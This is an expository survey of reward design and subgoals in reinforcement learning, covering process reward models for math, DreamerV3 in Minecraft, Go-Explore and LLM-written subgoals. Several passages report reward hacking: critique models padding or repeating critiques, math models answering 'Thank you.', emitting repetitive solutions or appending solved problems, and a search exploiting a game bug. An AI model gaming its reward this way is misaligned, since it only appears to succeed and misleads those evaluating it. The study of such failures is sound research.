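*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a language model that learned to write critiques like those of human reviewers. At first, its reward measured recall, the share of the human critiques that the model's critiques matched. If a person writes 4 critiques and the model writes 40 that include those 4, its recall is 100%, even though the other 36 match nothing. The model learned to write far too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its performance on benchmarks fell.

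The researchers switched to F1, which also accounts for the share of the model's critiques that match. In the example, F1 is only 0.18. After longer training, the model also learned to raise its reward by repeating identical critiques. Its responses became very long, and the process reward (for the critiques) rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then had the program that compares critiques check for repetition first. Each correction added a requirement that had probably seemed too obvious to state.

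### Step-level rewards for language models

A language model learning to solve mathematics problems often receives a reward only if its final answer is correct, which is a sparse reward for a long solution. A process reward model (PRM) is a second network that scores every step, so in effect each step becomes a subgoal. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that specifying accurate step-level rewards adds work because it requires expertise and careful annotation.

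Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a PRM on human labels and used it to train other models. They found that the usual method, which adds up the scores of all later steps, rewarded the models for thinking about a problem without solving it. Their alternative, PURE, uses the minimum. For a solution of $n$ steps with scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the return for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w, \end{cases}$$

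where $w$ is the step with the lowest score. In this made-up example, the last step contains an error:

| Step | Score | Return from adding | Return from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.7 | 1.6 | −0.9 |
| More planning | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| More planning | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| Correct calculation | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Adding the scores encourages all three planning steps and discourages the correct calculation because an error follows it. The model would also get a higher total by stopping after the planning (2.1 instead of 1.6), and ten planning steps would total 7. If the minimum score is used instead, extra planning steps never increase the return.

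Training on the sum of the step scores collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. When training used the minimum step score instead, the best saved version of the model averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% when only final answers were rewarded. On one of the benchmarks, models trained with step scores also needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy as models rewarded only for final answers.

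Taking the minimum delayed the exploitation but did not end it. Around step 270, the step scores went up while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all, and the PRM gave these replies high scores. The formula may contribute to this, because a model can raise its lowest score by leaving out steps. In the example, planning alone has a minimum of 0.7, which is higher than that of a correct solution whose weakest step scores 0.4.

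Cheng and colleagues blame the PRM's architecture, which scores each step without seeing later ones and so cannot detect that "Thank you." is the entire solution. They call this kind of exploitation inevitable with current designs. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives reason to doubt that. A PRM trained on human labels led to the same empty or nonsensical answers, but one trained without them, using the same type of model and the same dataset, led to exploitation only much later. When the researchers trained another PRM in the ordinary way on labels produced by the unsupervised one, the trivial exploit disappeared. The labels therefore also affect exploitation, and a designer may be able to avoid this exploit without a new architecture.

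PURE worked best when the model also received a reward for correct final answers on 800 of its 8,000 training problems. Training was stable, and its average score across five benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 53.3%. Nearly all of this gain came from AMC23, where the score rose from 60% to 82.5%. The average on the other four rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The stability is therefore better evidence for the mixed reward than the higher average is. With two other base models, the mixed reward also gave the best averages, by two to three points.

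When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step scores, checking some of the answers did not prevent training from collapsing. At training step 361, the model began producing long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted, and the collapse came four steps later. Giving these solutions no reward helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition test did not detect.

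Models can also exploit the number of steps. An earlier PURE formula subtracted more from solutions with many steps, so the model wrote its whole solution as one step. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models inflated the number of steps when the reward averaged step scores with a score for the outcome. Another reward formula led to single-step solutions unless the researchers added step penalties. In the same study, some models failed the given problem and then appended one that was already solved. The reward model scored the response as a whole and gave it the full reward of 1. Format restrictions prevented this.

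*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes training a model with a reward for each sentence that was faithful to the source text. The model learned to write sentences that were correct but added no information. The researchers then added a repetition penalty that compares each sentence only with the most similar earlier one, because comparing it with every similar earlier sentence could have penalized useful steps repeatedly in long solutions.

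### The Minecraft milestones

Rewards for intermediate steps have also worked well. In the game Minecraft, which has a large, randomly generated world, a player who wants a diamond has to gather materials and make a series of tools. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, later published in *Nature*) describes an agent called DreamerV3 that was trained to do this. It learns to predict the results of its actions and practises in the imagined outcomes. In each episode, the agent earned 1 point the first time it obtained each of 12 items. Four were simple wooden goods (a log, a plank, a stick and a crafting table). The others were pickaxes of wood, stone and iron, the diamond, and the cobblestone, ore, furnace and ingot needed to make the better pickaxes.

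This reward avoids several of the problems in the other cases. The agent cannot collect the same reward twice, and it can see which milestones it has already reached. It also keeps the point for a log after turning the log into planks, whereas the Lego arm lost its grasping reward by letting go. Nearly all the milestones are necessary for getting a diamond, so the agent has little reason to make a detour for one. The completion test checks what the agent is carrying, so the agent cannot pass it just by standing near a tree.

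The agent also lost 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost and gained 0.01 for each heart restored, so it gained nothing by hurting itself and then recovering. Hafner and colleagues did not investigate whether this reward helped.

The completion rule for the final milestone, collecting a diamond, had to be repaired. Testers who played the game found that the original environment ended an episode as soon as the player broke the diamond ore. Sometimes the diamond was still on the ground at that moment, so the agent received no reward for the diamond even though it had done almost everything right.

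DreamerV3 found at least one diamond within 100 million steps in all ten training runs, while none of the other algorithms tested found any. At the end of training, it still obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Its average return was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for the next best algorithm.

Hafner and colleagues emphasize that the agent learned from sparse rewards, without human data or a curriculum. The rewards are indeed sparse, at 12 milestones in up to 36,000 steps. But the milestones also give the agent a detailed route to the diamond. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps. With DreamerV3's discount rate of 0.997, a reward that far away has a present value of

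$$0.997^{24000} \approx 5 \times 10^{-32},$$

which is too small to guide learning from the start. A milestone 300 steps away still counts for about 0.41. Every algorithm in the comparison received the same milestones, so DreamerV3's lead is a result of how it learns. The comparison does not measure how much the milestones contributed, but the discounting suggests that the agent needed them or something similar.

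The later system in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) learned the diamond task entirely from recorded play. Half of its training sequences completed a subtask, so the subtask list still influenced what it learned.

### Single-level agents and hierarchies

In most of these cases, the agent learned from intermediate rewards added to a reward for the result. In the others, it had no separate reward for the result at all:

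| Case | Intermediate reward | Reward for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Lego arm, Popov and colleagues | reaching and grasping | stacking, in the same total |
| CoastRunners, OpenAI | targets | none |
| NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues | messages | finding the oracle, in the same total |
| Mathematics with step scores only, Cheng and colleagues | each step | none |
| Mathematics with some checked answers, Cheng and colleagues | each step | correct answers, in the same total |
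| Step inflation, *ScalePRM* | each step | outcome score, in the same average |
| Minecraft, Hafner and colleagues | 11 items | the diamond, in the same total |

None of these agents had a controller with its own subgoal reward and a meta-controller that learned only from the task reward. The critique and faithfulness rewards also trained a single model directly. A hierarchy might have avoided some of the failures. In CoastRunners, a meta-controller rewarded only for finishing would gain nothing by repeatedly choosing the same three targets, but the agent had no reward for finishing. A meta-controller that learned from the game's score would still be rewarded for circling. Similarly, a meta-controller in NetHack would still receive 50 points for a hallucinated oracle.

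Separating the rewards would not have stopped the Lego arm from flipping the brick either. The meta-controller could switch to another subgoal because the grasping subgoal never led to a stacked brick, but it could not correct the test for grasping.

A bad grip could be an even bigger problem in a hierarchy. When a single-level agent succeeds in stacking, the reward also increases the value of the grip that made it possible. A controller rewarded only for lifting the brick gets the same reward for any grip that lifts it. The designer would have to require a suitable grip in the completion test or give the subtask a higher reward for it, as in MAXQ.

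Separated hierarchies have failed in similar ways, as Dietterich's two-room robot and hierarchical DQN's reward for reaching a locked door show.

More failures have been recorded in single-level agents, but this does not mean that hierarchies are safer. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of such exploits by 2020, but they drew them from existing lists and contributions, so the collection does not measure how often each type of agent fails. Failures in a hierarchy may also be harder to notice. A boat that goes in circles and gets a record score attracts attention, but a controller that passes a flawed subgoal test may only leave the whole agent with a low score, which researchers could easily mistake for slow learning.

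A fair comparison would train both types of agent with the same subgoals and the same faulty tests. The existing cases give good reason to expect that a hierarchy with a sound task reward would produce fewer loops, but they offer little evidence that its controller would behave better.

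## What happens when the hand-picked subgoals are taken away

The cleanest way to measure what hand-picked subgoals contribute is to remove them, keep everything else the same, and train the agent again. Kulkarni and colleagues did not do this with hierarchical DQN, which scored about 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge. Over the next few years, several researchers replaced the designer's subgoals with ones the agent could find for itself, but they usually changed other parts of the agent too. Experiments with Go-Explore and AgentOWL come closer to a controlled test because they compare the same basic algorithm with more and less information about the game.

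### Subgoals from the agent's own experience

Rafati and Noelle (2018), in *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, kept the two levels of hierarchical DQN but removed its list of objects. Their program instead searches the agent's memory of recent steps for possible subgoals. Some are anomalies, steps unlike most others, such as one that brings a large reward or changes the whole screen at once. The program then groups the remaining states by similarity, using K-means clustering, and takes the centre of each group as a subgoal. In Montezuma's Revenge, it used ten groups, repeated the search every 100,000 steps and ended up with 11 subgoals. The places it found included the key, doors, ladders and rope.

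After 2.5 million steps of pre-training and about 2 million more steps, the agent regularly collected the full 400 points. Hierarchical DQN had reached the same score with almost the same amount of training. Clustering may therefore be able to replace everything the designer's list contributed. But both agents had reached the room's maximum score, so one method could still be better than the other, and Rafati and Noelle did not run their own program with hand-picked subgoals.

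They also still supplied the first subgoals. During pre-training, the controller practised reaching places chosen by a custom edge detector, on the assumption that edges in the image suggest objects. The agent can detect a large reward as an anomaly only after receiving it, and it found all its rewarding subgoals during pre-training, so it must have reached the key while practising on the edge detector's places. The edge detector still requires less designer knowledge than hand-picked subgoals, since it needs no description of a ladder and might work in many other games.

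In a simpler test on a grid of four rooms, the agent earned 10 points for reaching a key and 40 for then reaching a lock. Rafati and Noelle first used four clusters because they knew there were four rooms, but six or eight worked equally well. After about 40,000 episodes, their hierarchical agent succeeded every time, while a single-level agent reached the key and stayed there. However, the state did not include whether the agent held the key, so the single-level agent could not tell when to leave for the lock. The hierarchical agent could infer whether it held the key from its current subgoal, the same advantage that complicated the comparison on Kulkarni and colleagues' six-state chain.

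Rafati and Noelle also changed the controller's reward to +1 for reaching the subgoal and $\min(r, -1)$ for any other step, where $r$ is the task's own reward. The controller therefore receives any penalty larger than 1, such as the −2 for walking into a wall. This partly corrects the distortion in hierarchical DQN, whose controller ignores the task's penalties.

In *Deriving Subgoals Autonomously to Accelerate Learning in Sparse Reward Domains*, Dann, Zambetta and Thangarajah (2019) derived subgoals directly from raw pixels and designed a new intrinsic reward that uses them. They considered earlier agents either dependent on human knowledge or slow to find subgoals. Their agent performed about as well as the best methods of the time on three Atari games with sparse rewards. This is evidence that a competitive agent did not need hand-picked subgoals, but the study compared complete agents,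 so it does not show how much such subgoals would have added.

### Changing the screen as a subgoal

Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the objects with a goal that makes sense in almost any video game, which is to change something on the screen. In one version of their agent, the program divides the image into 36 square patches, and the meta-controller picks a patch every 100 steps. At each step, the controller's reward for patch $k$ is

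$$r^{\text{int}}_k = 0.05 \times \frac{\text{change in patch } k}{\text{change in the whole image}},$$

where the change is the sum of the squared differences between one frame and the next. In the other version, the meta-controller picks one of 32 features that the agent's own network has learned to detect, and the controller earns reward for changing how strongly the network responds to that feature. Nobody has to tell either version where the ladders are.

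The controller learned to walk to the chosen patch and then jump around in it, because jumping changes the pixels. In one recorded sequence, the meta-controller picked a patch on the ladder leading to the key. It then picked another patch, but the controller still went on to collect the key.

It could do this because, unlike the controller in hierarchical DQN, it also learned from the game's score:

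$$r = \beta\, r^{\text{ext}} + (1-\beta)\, r^{\text{int}}.$$

A weight of $\beta = 0.75$ worked best in all four games in which Dilokthanakul and colleagues compared weights. With $\beta = 1$, the agent did about as well as plain A3C, so the gain at 0.75 came from the subgoal reward. With $\beta = 0$, the controller learned only from the subgoal reward, as in hierarchical DQN, and did very poorly. Dilokthanakul and colleagues argue that giving the controller a share of the task's reward makes it less important for the subgoals to be complete or carefully designed. This is plausible, since a controller rewarded only for changing patches of the screen gets no reward for learning the finer movements that earn points.

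On Montezuma's Revenge, the version with learned features beat plain A3C. It also used less than a fifth as many observations to reach about the same best score as the feudal network, a two-level agent that learns its own goals. The comparison with the feudal network is rough because the two agents played under different rules for adding randomness to the game.

In a November 2017 update to their paper, Dilokthanakul and colleagues reported that a single-level A3C agent trained on the same mixture of rewards did about as well in Montezuma's Revenge as their two-level agent. They concluded that the meta-controller's decisions had contributed little, and that the intrinsic reward had mainly helped the network learn useful features.

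Like the earlier tie between hierarchical DQN and a single-level agent with progress rewards, this result suggests that the extra reward mattered more than the second level.

### A description of the game instead of a list of objects

In *Deep Abstract Q-Networks*, Roderick, Grimm and Tellex (2018) replaced the list of objects with a state abstraction, a short description that leaves out most of the detail on the screen. For Montezuma's Revenge, the description has 12 parts: the explorer's location (the room and one of nine equal sectors within it), whether the explorer has collected each of four keys, whether each of six doors is unlocked, and how many keys the explorer holds.

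Any change from one abstract state to another can become a subgoal. The agent starts with an empty list, explores from each new abstract state, and adds a subgoal whenever it sees a new change. The designer decides which differences between states count, and the agent builds the list of subgoals from them.

Roderick and colleagues compared the number of rooms their agent discovered with the results of two agents that had no such description:

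| Agent | Rooms discovered with several lives | Rooms discovered with one life |
|---|---|---|
| State abstraction | 6 | 6 |
| Double DQN, an improved DQN | 2 | 1 |
| Exploration bonus | 15 | 1 |

The agents had the same budget of 50 million frames, but the evidence is thin because Roderick and colleagues trained each of their agents only once. The researchers who invented the bonus reported the figure of 15 rooms. When Roderick and colleagues implemented the bonus themselves, the agent discovered only 7 to 10.

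The bonus worked well with several lives because the agent could avoid walking back to the doors. After picking up the key, it let the explorer die, and the explorer reappeared near the doors still holding the key. An agent with one life has to walk back through places it has visited many times, where the bonus is small. The agent with the state abstraction could learn to do this because it treats the same place with and without the key as different states.

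The value of the designer's knowledge therefore depended on how many lives the agent had. With one life, the agent left the first room only when it had that knowledge, but with several lives, a bonus that used no knowledge of keys or doors led it to more rooms.

The agent with the abstraction stopped at six rooms because the others lie beyond timed traps, such as bridges that appear and disappear. It explored new areas at random and never got past a trap, so it never added a subgoal on the far side to its list. Its description of the game also left out the timing of the bridges.

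Choosing the sectors seems to take more care than Roderick and colleagues suggest. They describe their choice as arbitrary and expect any sufficiently fine division to work equally well, but they had to stop the program from registering a new sector while the explorer was falling, because the agent could otherwise reach a subgoal and immediately die. For a simplified version of the game, they drew the sectors by hand and made more of them along narrow paths where one wrong step is fatal. For another game, Venture, they wrote a new nine-part description and used a finer grid for the hallway.

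### Go-Explore with and without game variables

Go-Explore's designers also have to decide which states count as different, even though the algorithm has no meta-controller or subgoal rewards. The algorithm sorts states into groups called cells (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019). It picks a cell it has already visited, returns to it and tries random actions for up to 100 steps. If it enters a new cell, it saves the state and the route. Once it has found high-scoring routes, it trains a neural network to do at least as well when the game contains some randomness.

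Ecoffet and colleagues ran the algorithm with two definitions of a cell:

| Definition | What distinguishes one cell from another | Average score of the trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunken screen | a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness | 43,763 |
| Game variables | the explorer's position on a coarse grid, the room, the level, and the rooms where the explorer found the keys it holds | 666,474 |

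These averages come from tests with more randomness than the tests behind the 35,000 and 2,000,000 points in Uber's first announcement. The final networks play from pixels alone in both cases, so the game variables helped only in the search for good routes. The score was about 15 times as high when the search used those variables.

That ratio probably exaggerates how much the knowledge helped, because the levels from the third onward are nearly identical. A network that can finish the third level can keep earning points on the later ones, and the best run finished 1,441 levels. With the shrunken screen, 57 of 100 searches finished the first level within 1.2 billion frames, and only one finished the second. An improvement in exploration that gets the agent from the first level to the third can therefore multiply the score many times. Ecoffet and colleagues also tuned each version's settings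 separately, so the versions differed in more than their definition of a cell.

The version without game variables required no knowledge of ladders or keys, but it still used some information about the game. Ecoffet and colleagues tuned the size of the shrunken image and the number of brightness levels to the task with a grid search, which means trying many combinations and keeping the best one.

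A person also had to intervene when the search, which had no hand-picked subgoals, exploited a bug to raise the game's own score. After a certain sequence of actions, the explorer can stay in the treasure room at the end of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. The highest-scoring route used this bug in 51 of the 57 searches that finished the first level. Ecoffet and colleagues removed those routes before training the networks.

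### The dispute over Go-Explore

Irpan wrote that the knowledge added through the game variables "isn't a big deal" because Uber had also reported a result without it. His main complaint was that, during training, Go-Explore returned to old states by restoring a saved game or repeating a recorded sequence of actions. Restoring a saved game requires a simulator that the program can reset, and repeating recorded actions requires a game without randomness. The method Uber compared it with had used neither technique.

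He also doubted that an agent could always learn to handle randomness afterwards. In his example, an archer can aim at a tiny bullseye worth 100 points or a wide one worth 50. The tiny one is the better target if there is no wind during the search. But learning to hit it in strong, unpredictable wind may then be impossible, even though the wide one would still be easy to hit.

Ecoffet and colleagues replied that some tasks involve randomness during training and others only when the finished agent is used. Robots, for example, often train in simulators, where a program can remove the randomness and reset the simulation. They saw no reason to give up that advantage if the final policy is reliable. They also answered another of Irpan's criticisms by testing their networks with random repetition of the previous action, as the earlier record holders had done. But they limited their claims to tasks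 that allow training without randomness.

*First return, then explore*, the updated paper published in *Nature* in 2021, added a version of Go-Explore that trains a policy to return to earlier cells, so it no longer has to restore saved games and can handle randomness throughout training. This addresses much of Irpan's complaint about the training setup, but the designer still has to define a cell.

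Irpan was right to object that resets made the comparison with other algorithms unfair. They matter less when comparing the two versions of Go-Explore, since both could use them. Resets alone cannot explain the difference in score between the versions, however much the game variables helped.

### AgentOWL and the order of the goals

Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026) report a narrower test, using their system AgentOWL, in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*. They selected a few rooms in each of three Atari games, made touching each object in those rooms a goal, and ordered the goals by difficulty. They then changed the order for Montezuma's Revenge but kept the same goals.

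The agent learns an option for each goal, and each option can call options learned earlier. A language model writes small programs that help predict what each option will achieve, so the agent can compare plans before trying them in the game. If the agent cannot yet reach a new goal, the language model picks a goal the agent has already mastered as a first step toward it. A goal counts as mastered when its option succeeds in at least half of its last 100 attempts.

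All the methods in this comparison trained for 5 million steps, with three runs each:

| Method | Who ordered the goals | Average number of goals mastered, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentOWL | people | 18.00 |
| AgentOWL | a language model | 16.33 |
| AgentOWL | nobody (random order) | 16.67 |
| DQN | people | 13.00 |
| Goal-conditioned DQN, which uses one network for all goals | people | 13.00 |
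| Hierarchical DQN, which is AgentOWL without its predictions | people | 13.00 |

The averages and their standard errors (1.67 for the language model's order and 0.67 for the random one) determine each run's result. With the language model's order, two runs mastered all 18 goals and one mastered 13. With a random order, one run mastered 18 and two mastered 16. Three runs per order are too few to say which of the two is better. The manual order seemed to help, but only by one or two goals on average.

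A bad order could do more harm than it did in this experiment. In the runs with new orders, the program moved a goal to the back of the queue if the agent failed to master it within a certain number of steps, so an agent that started with a hard goal could learn easier ones and come back to it later. The experiment therefore measures how much the manual order helped compared with an order that the program could partly repair.

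This comparison does not measure what the goals themselves contributed. Someone still had to choose the rooms and write the rule that every object in them is a goal. AgentOWL also receives the objects and their coordinates from an existing program, OCAtari, instead of having to find them in the pixels. The baselines had all of this help plus the manual order, but never got past 13 goals. The difference between 13 and AgentOWL's 18 therefore comes from the rest of AgentOWL, including any information the language model supplies about useful first steps.

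Every method also started with a rough estimate of how good each state was, based on how close the explorer was to the object it had to touch:

$$h = 5\left(1 - \frac{\text{distance}}{400}\right)$$

The distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances in pixels. By Wiewiora's equivalence, an initial estimate like this works much like a shaping reward for moving toward the object. It gives AgentOWL no advantage over the baselines, but all of them might have mastered fewer goals without it.

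Making every object a goal takes less judgment than choosing Kulkarni and colleagues' short list, in which almost every object was useful. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested whether AgentOWL could tell the useful goals from the others. They erased what its options had learned, kept its predictions, and trained it only to touch the key. The options for objects on the way to the key improved greatly, while those for objects elsewhere remained poor, so the agent could identify the useful goals when given a complete list. Piriyakulkij and colleagues expect this approach to work only with fewer than about 100 goals, because computation grows with the length of the list.

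### What designers still choose

If a program discovers the subgoals, the designer no longer has to make some of the six decisions in a subgoal specification, mainly which conditions to include as subgoals. The designer still has to choose the features for comparing states, how long the agent pursues a subgoal, and what makes a state worth pursuing. Go-Explore's designers make similar choices, although its cells are places to explore from rather than subgoals with their own rewards.

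| Method | Features | Time scale | Discovery criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafati and Noelle | screen images, with edges for the first subgoals | until the agent reaches the subgoal or runs out of time | unusual steps and the centres of clusters |
| Dilokthanakul and colleagues | patches of the screen or learned features | 100 steps | whether the agent can change the feature |
| Roderick and colleagues | room, sector, keys and doors | up to 500 steps | any new change in the description |
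| Go-Explore | shrunken screen or game variables | up to 100 random actions from each cell | any new cell |

The choice of features limits what the agent can discover. Go-Explore's shrunken image has 88 pixels, each averaging an area of about 15 by 26 pixels on the original screen. If an object is too small to change any of these averages noticeably, the algorithm may put the states with and without it in the same cell. The image worked in Montezuma's Revenge, probably because much of the screen stays the same and the explorer's movements stand out. It did not work well in Pitfall, where Go-Explore's average of 59,494 points relied on the explorer's position and the room instead.

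A time setting can also suit one game and not another. Dilokthanakul and colleagues tried training their controller on sequences of 20 and 100 steps. The longer sequences greatly improved its score in Montezuma's Revenge but eliminated its advantage over plain A3C in Frostbite. For their final comparison, they used the same subgoals in all four games but trained on 100-step sequences in two games and 20-step sequences in the other two.

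The discovery criterion may also produce far too many subgoals. Rafati and Noelle discuss an earlier method that analyses a map of all the transitions between states and produces thousands of candidates in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Some are useful, but the only published ways to find those relied on knowledge of the game. In that case, the designer has to filter a list of subgoals instead of writing one.

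*Discovering Temporal Structure*, the 2025 survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, notes that it is still unclear what makes a structure good. Without a criterion that works for every task, a designer has to guess which one fits, and a bad guess can hold the agent back just as a bad list of subgoals can. For example, a criterion that favours places the agent can change would be of little use in a task where the agent mostly has to wait.

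Whether discovery reduces task-specific knowledge therefore depends on how much the designer has to change for the next task. Dilokthanakul and colleagues used patches of the screen in several games without redrawing them. Rafati and Noelle's edge detector might also carry over to other tasks, although they tried it in only one room. The descriptions by Roderick and colleagues do not carry over, because a person has to write new ones for each game. These descriptions contain much of the same knowledge as a list of subgoals, expressed as features.

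Researchers can also add knowledge of a task without writing any of it down. If they try many image sizes in Montezuma's Revenge and keep the one with the best result, they have used the game to choose the agent's features. The score then no longer shows how the method would do in an unfamiliar game. A fairer test would be to fix the features, time scale and criterion in advance, then train the agent on a game that wasn't used to choose them.

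## Subgoals written by language models

Language models have read a great deal about keys, doors and ladders, so they can often name sensible subgoals for a task that nobody has divided up before. Researchers have therefore started to ask them for the kind of subgoals that Kulkarni and colleagues chose by hand. The usual pipeline has four stages:

1. A person describes the task in words, often adding parts of the environment's program code.
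2. A language model proposes subgoals or writes code that rewards them.
3. A program or another model checks whether the agent has reached each subgoal.
4. The agent trains on the resulting rewards.

People still contribute at every stage. They decide what the description mentions and write the prompt, which usually fixes the format of the subgoals and often includes worked examples. They also write the checking program, or the instructions for the model that does the checking. For training, they set the size of the subgoal rewards and provide a task reward that can expose bad subgoals. The amount of work varies greatly between systems.

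### Back in the first room

In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Qin and colleagues (2026) return to the first room of Montezuma's Revenge with an agent called LLM-SOARL. Yao and colleagues chose the five true-or-false propositions that describe each situation. Four give the explorer's location (middle ladder, right door, left ladder or right ladder), and the fifth records whether the explorer has the key. The propositions seem to refer to the same objects as the subgoals of hierarchical DQN ten years earlier, except for the left door, which is missing.

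The agent explores at random until one of the propositions changes, then turns that change into an option. A planner looks for sequences of options with a higher total reward, and a controller learns to carry out each option. The controller earns a bonus of 100 for completing an option, the same reward the game gives for the key.

The language model mainly labels the options. It receives the propositions before and after a change and returns a label such as *act(RightLadder, MiddleLadder)*. The explorer makes this move both with and without the key, and because the label is the same in both cases, the agent can reuse the policy it has already learned.

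This saves training time but hardly any design work. In Office World, a simpler test environment, the handwritten prompt explains what each of four values means, lists the permitted labels and gives an example. A programmer could write a short rule that produces the same labels. Someone also has to know which details a label can safely omit. If carrying the key changed how the explorer had to move, a shared label could lead the agent to reuse the wrong policy.

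The language model also interprets instructions. Yao and colleagues added a blue stone to the room and told the agent not to touch it. The model picked out the word "stone", and a mapping supplied with the system linked it to a proposition that the program could test. Touching the stone ended the episode with a penalty. The agent had to learn from this penalty to avoid the stone, and it kept touching it for about the first 1.5 million training samples.

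### Choosing a decomposition by trial

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026), in *Skill-Latent Rewards*, use a language model to divide tasks into subgoals. Their system, SKILL-LR, prompts the model for several lists of subgoals, trains an agent on each and keeps the list with the highest average return. One of their tasks is DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. A list of three subgoals (pick up the key, open the door, reach the goal) did better there than a list of five that also included walking to the key and to the door.

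Testing the lists is safer than trusting the model's first answer, but it takes more computation, since ten candidate lists require training ten agents. The test also relies on the task reward measuring what the designer wants. If OpenAI had used the game score to choose subgoals for its boat in CoastRunners, it would have favoured whichever list led the boat to score the most by circling. And if the reward is very sparse, all the agents may score zero, so the designer can't tell which list is best. DoorKey avoids this problem because it is easy enough that an agent trained on the task reward alone also learned to solve it.

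To identify the current subgoal, SKILL-LR uses CLIP, a neural network that measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP needed extra training on images from the game, which a program labeled by reading the game's internal state. The label is picking up the key until the agent has it, opening the door until the door is open, and reaching the goal after that. Writing this program requires the same knowledge as writing the completion tests by hand.

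The program also gives the wrong label if the agent opens the door and then drops the key. The label goes back to picking up the key, which the agent no longer needs. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison report that CLIP correctly identified the subgoal in this situation as reaching the goal, which is encouraging but only a single example. CLIP had learned to match the program's labels on all its training data after only 30 updates, so that data probably contained few or no such cases.

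The language model writes the reward too. It drafts several functions that evaluate each step in light of the current subgoal, and after a trial run it selects one. Another network, $F$, learns to predict the episode's total reward from these evaluations, and the agent's reward is the change in the prediction:

$$\hat r_{t+1} = F(z_{t+1}) - F(z_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the evaluation of step $t$. As in potential-based shaping, temporary rises in the prediction cancel out, apart from the effect of discounting.

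In DoorKey, SKILL-LR learned faster than every other method over four runs. One of those methods was a version of SKILL-LR whose reward ignored the current subgoal, so the result is good evidence that the subgoals helped. But the agent trained on the task reward alone eventually caught up and sometimes finished about 5% higher. A full comparison of the training each method required would also include the agents trained on the rejected lists.

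A harder task, Unlock-to-Unlock, has two keys and two doors. To simplify it, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison removed the action for dropping a key, so the agent could carry both. Only SKILL-LR and the plain agent trained successfully in all three runs. Numerical errors stopped most runs of the other methods, so the comparison with them provides little evidence about subgoals.

### Separate rewards for the two levels

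In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) use a language model to specify how an agent should carry out a task. In one of their environments, iTHOR, a simulated household robot moves apples and eggs from a table to a sink. A person might want the robot to alternate between apples and eggs, and to keep away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg.

Their method, L2HR, gives each level of the agent its own reward:

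$$r_H(o^-,s,o) = r_{\text{task}}(s,o) + \tilde r_H(o^-,s,o)$$

$$r_L(s,o,a) = r_{\text{subtask}}(s,o,a) + \tilde r_L(s,o,a)$$

The high-level reward $r_H$ trains the choice of option $o$ in state $s$ and can depend on the previous option $o^-$. It includes $r_{\text{task}}$, the task reward the agent expects while the option runs. The low-level reward $r_L$ trains the individual actions $a$ and includes $r_{\text{subtask}}$, a reward for completing the option. The language model writes only the two terms with a tilde.

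Qian and colleagues prove that such a pair can express instructions that a single "flat" reward $\tilde r(s,a)$ cannot. Suppose the robot has delivered one apple and one egg and is standing at the sink. If the state records where everything is but not what the robot delivered last, a flat reward has to score its next move the same way whether that was the apple or the egg. But the robot should next fetch the kind of item it didn't just deliver. A step past the stool can also be the same action in the same state whether the robot is going to fetch an apple or an egg, so only a reward that depends on the current option can penalize the step in one case and not the other.

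The proof assumes a fixed state description. If a designer added the last delivery and the current option to the state, a single reward could express both rules. Reward machines add the same sort of memory by recording which stage of the task the agent has reached.

L2HR takes the options, the task reward and the reward for completing each subtask as inputs, so it does not generate the subtasks itself. The prompt also includes parts of the environment's code, the approximate size of the task reward, and the person's instructions, already sorted into upper-level and lower-level instructions.

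For each setting, the language model GPT-4o wrote 24 candidate rewards. The program discarded code that didn't run, trained agents on the rest and kept those that completed enough of the task. Qian and colleagues then checked how many of these agents earned the highest possible score for both completing the task and following the instructions:

| Environment | Instructions | Flat reward | Two-level reward |
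|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | deliver all supplies of one type first, and avoid danger zones while carrying supplies | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| iTHOR | alternate between apples and eggs, and avoid the stool when handling eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | chop the ingredients in a given order | 10.0% | 92.9% |

These percentages exclude candidates that failed at the task. In Rescue World, 69.2% is 9 of 13 agents. Of all 24 candidates, only 9 produced a fully satisfactory agent.

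In Kitchen, a flat reward can express the chopping order, but only one flat candidate did so correctly. Code for a flat reward must use coordinates to determine whether the agent is chopping an onion, while the two-level reward can refer to an existing "chop onion" option. Much of the two-level reward's advantage therefore came from options that people had defined. The prompts may also have contributed, because the prompt for flat rewards combined all the instructions into a single description.

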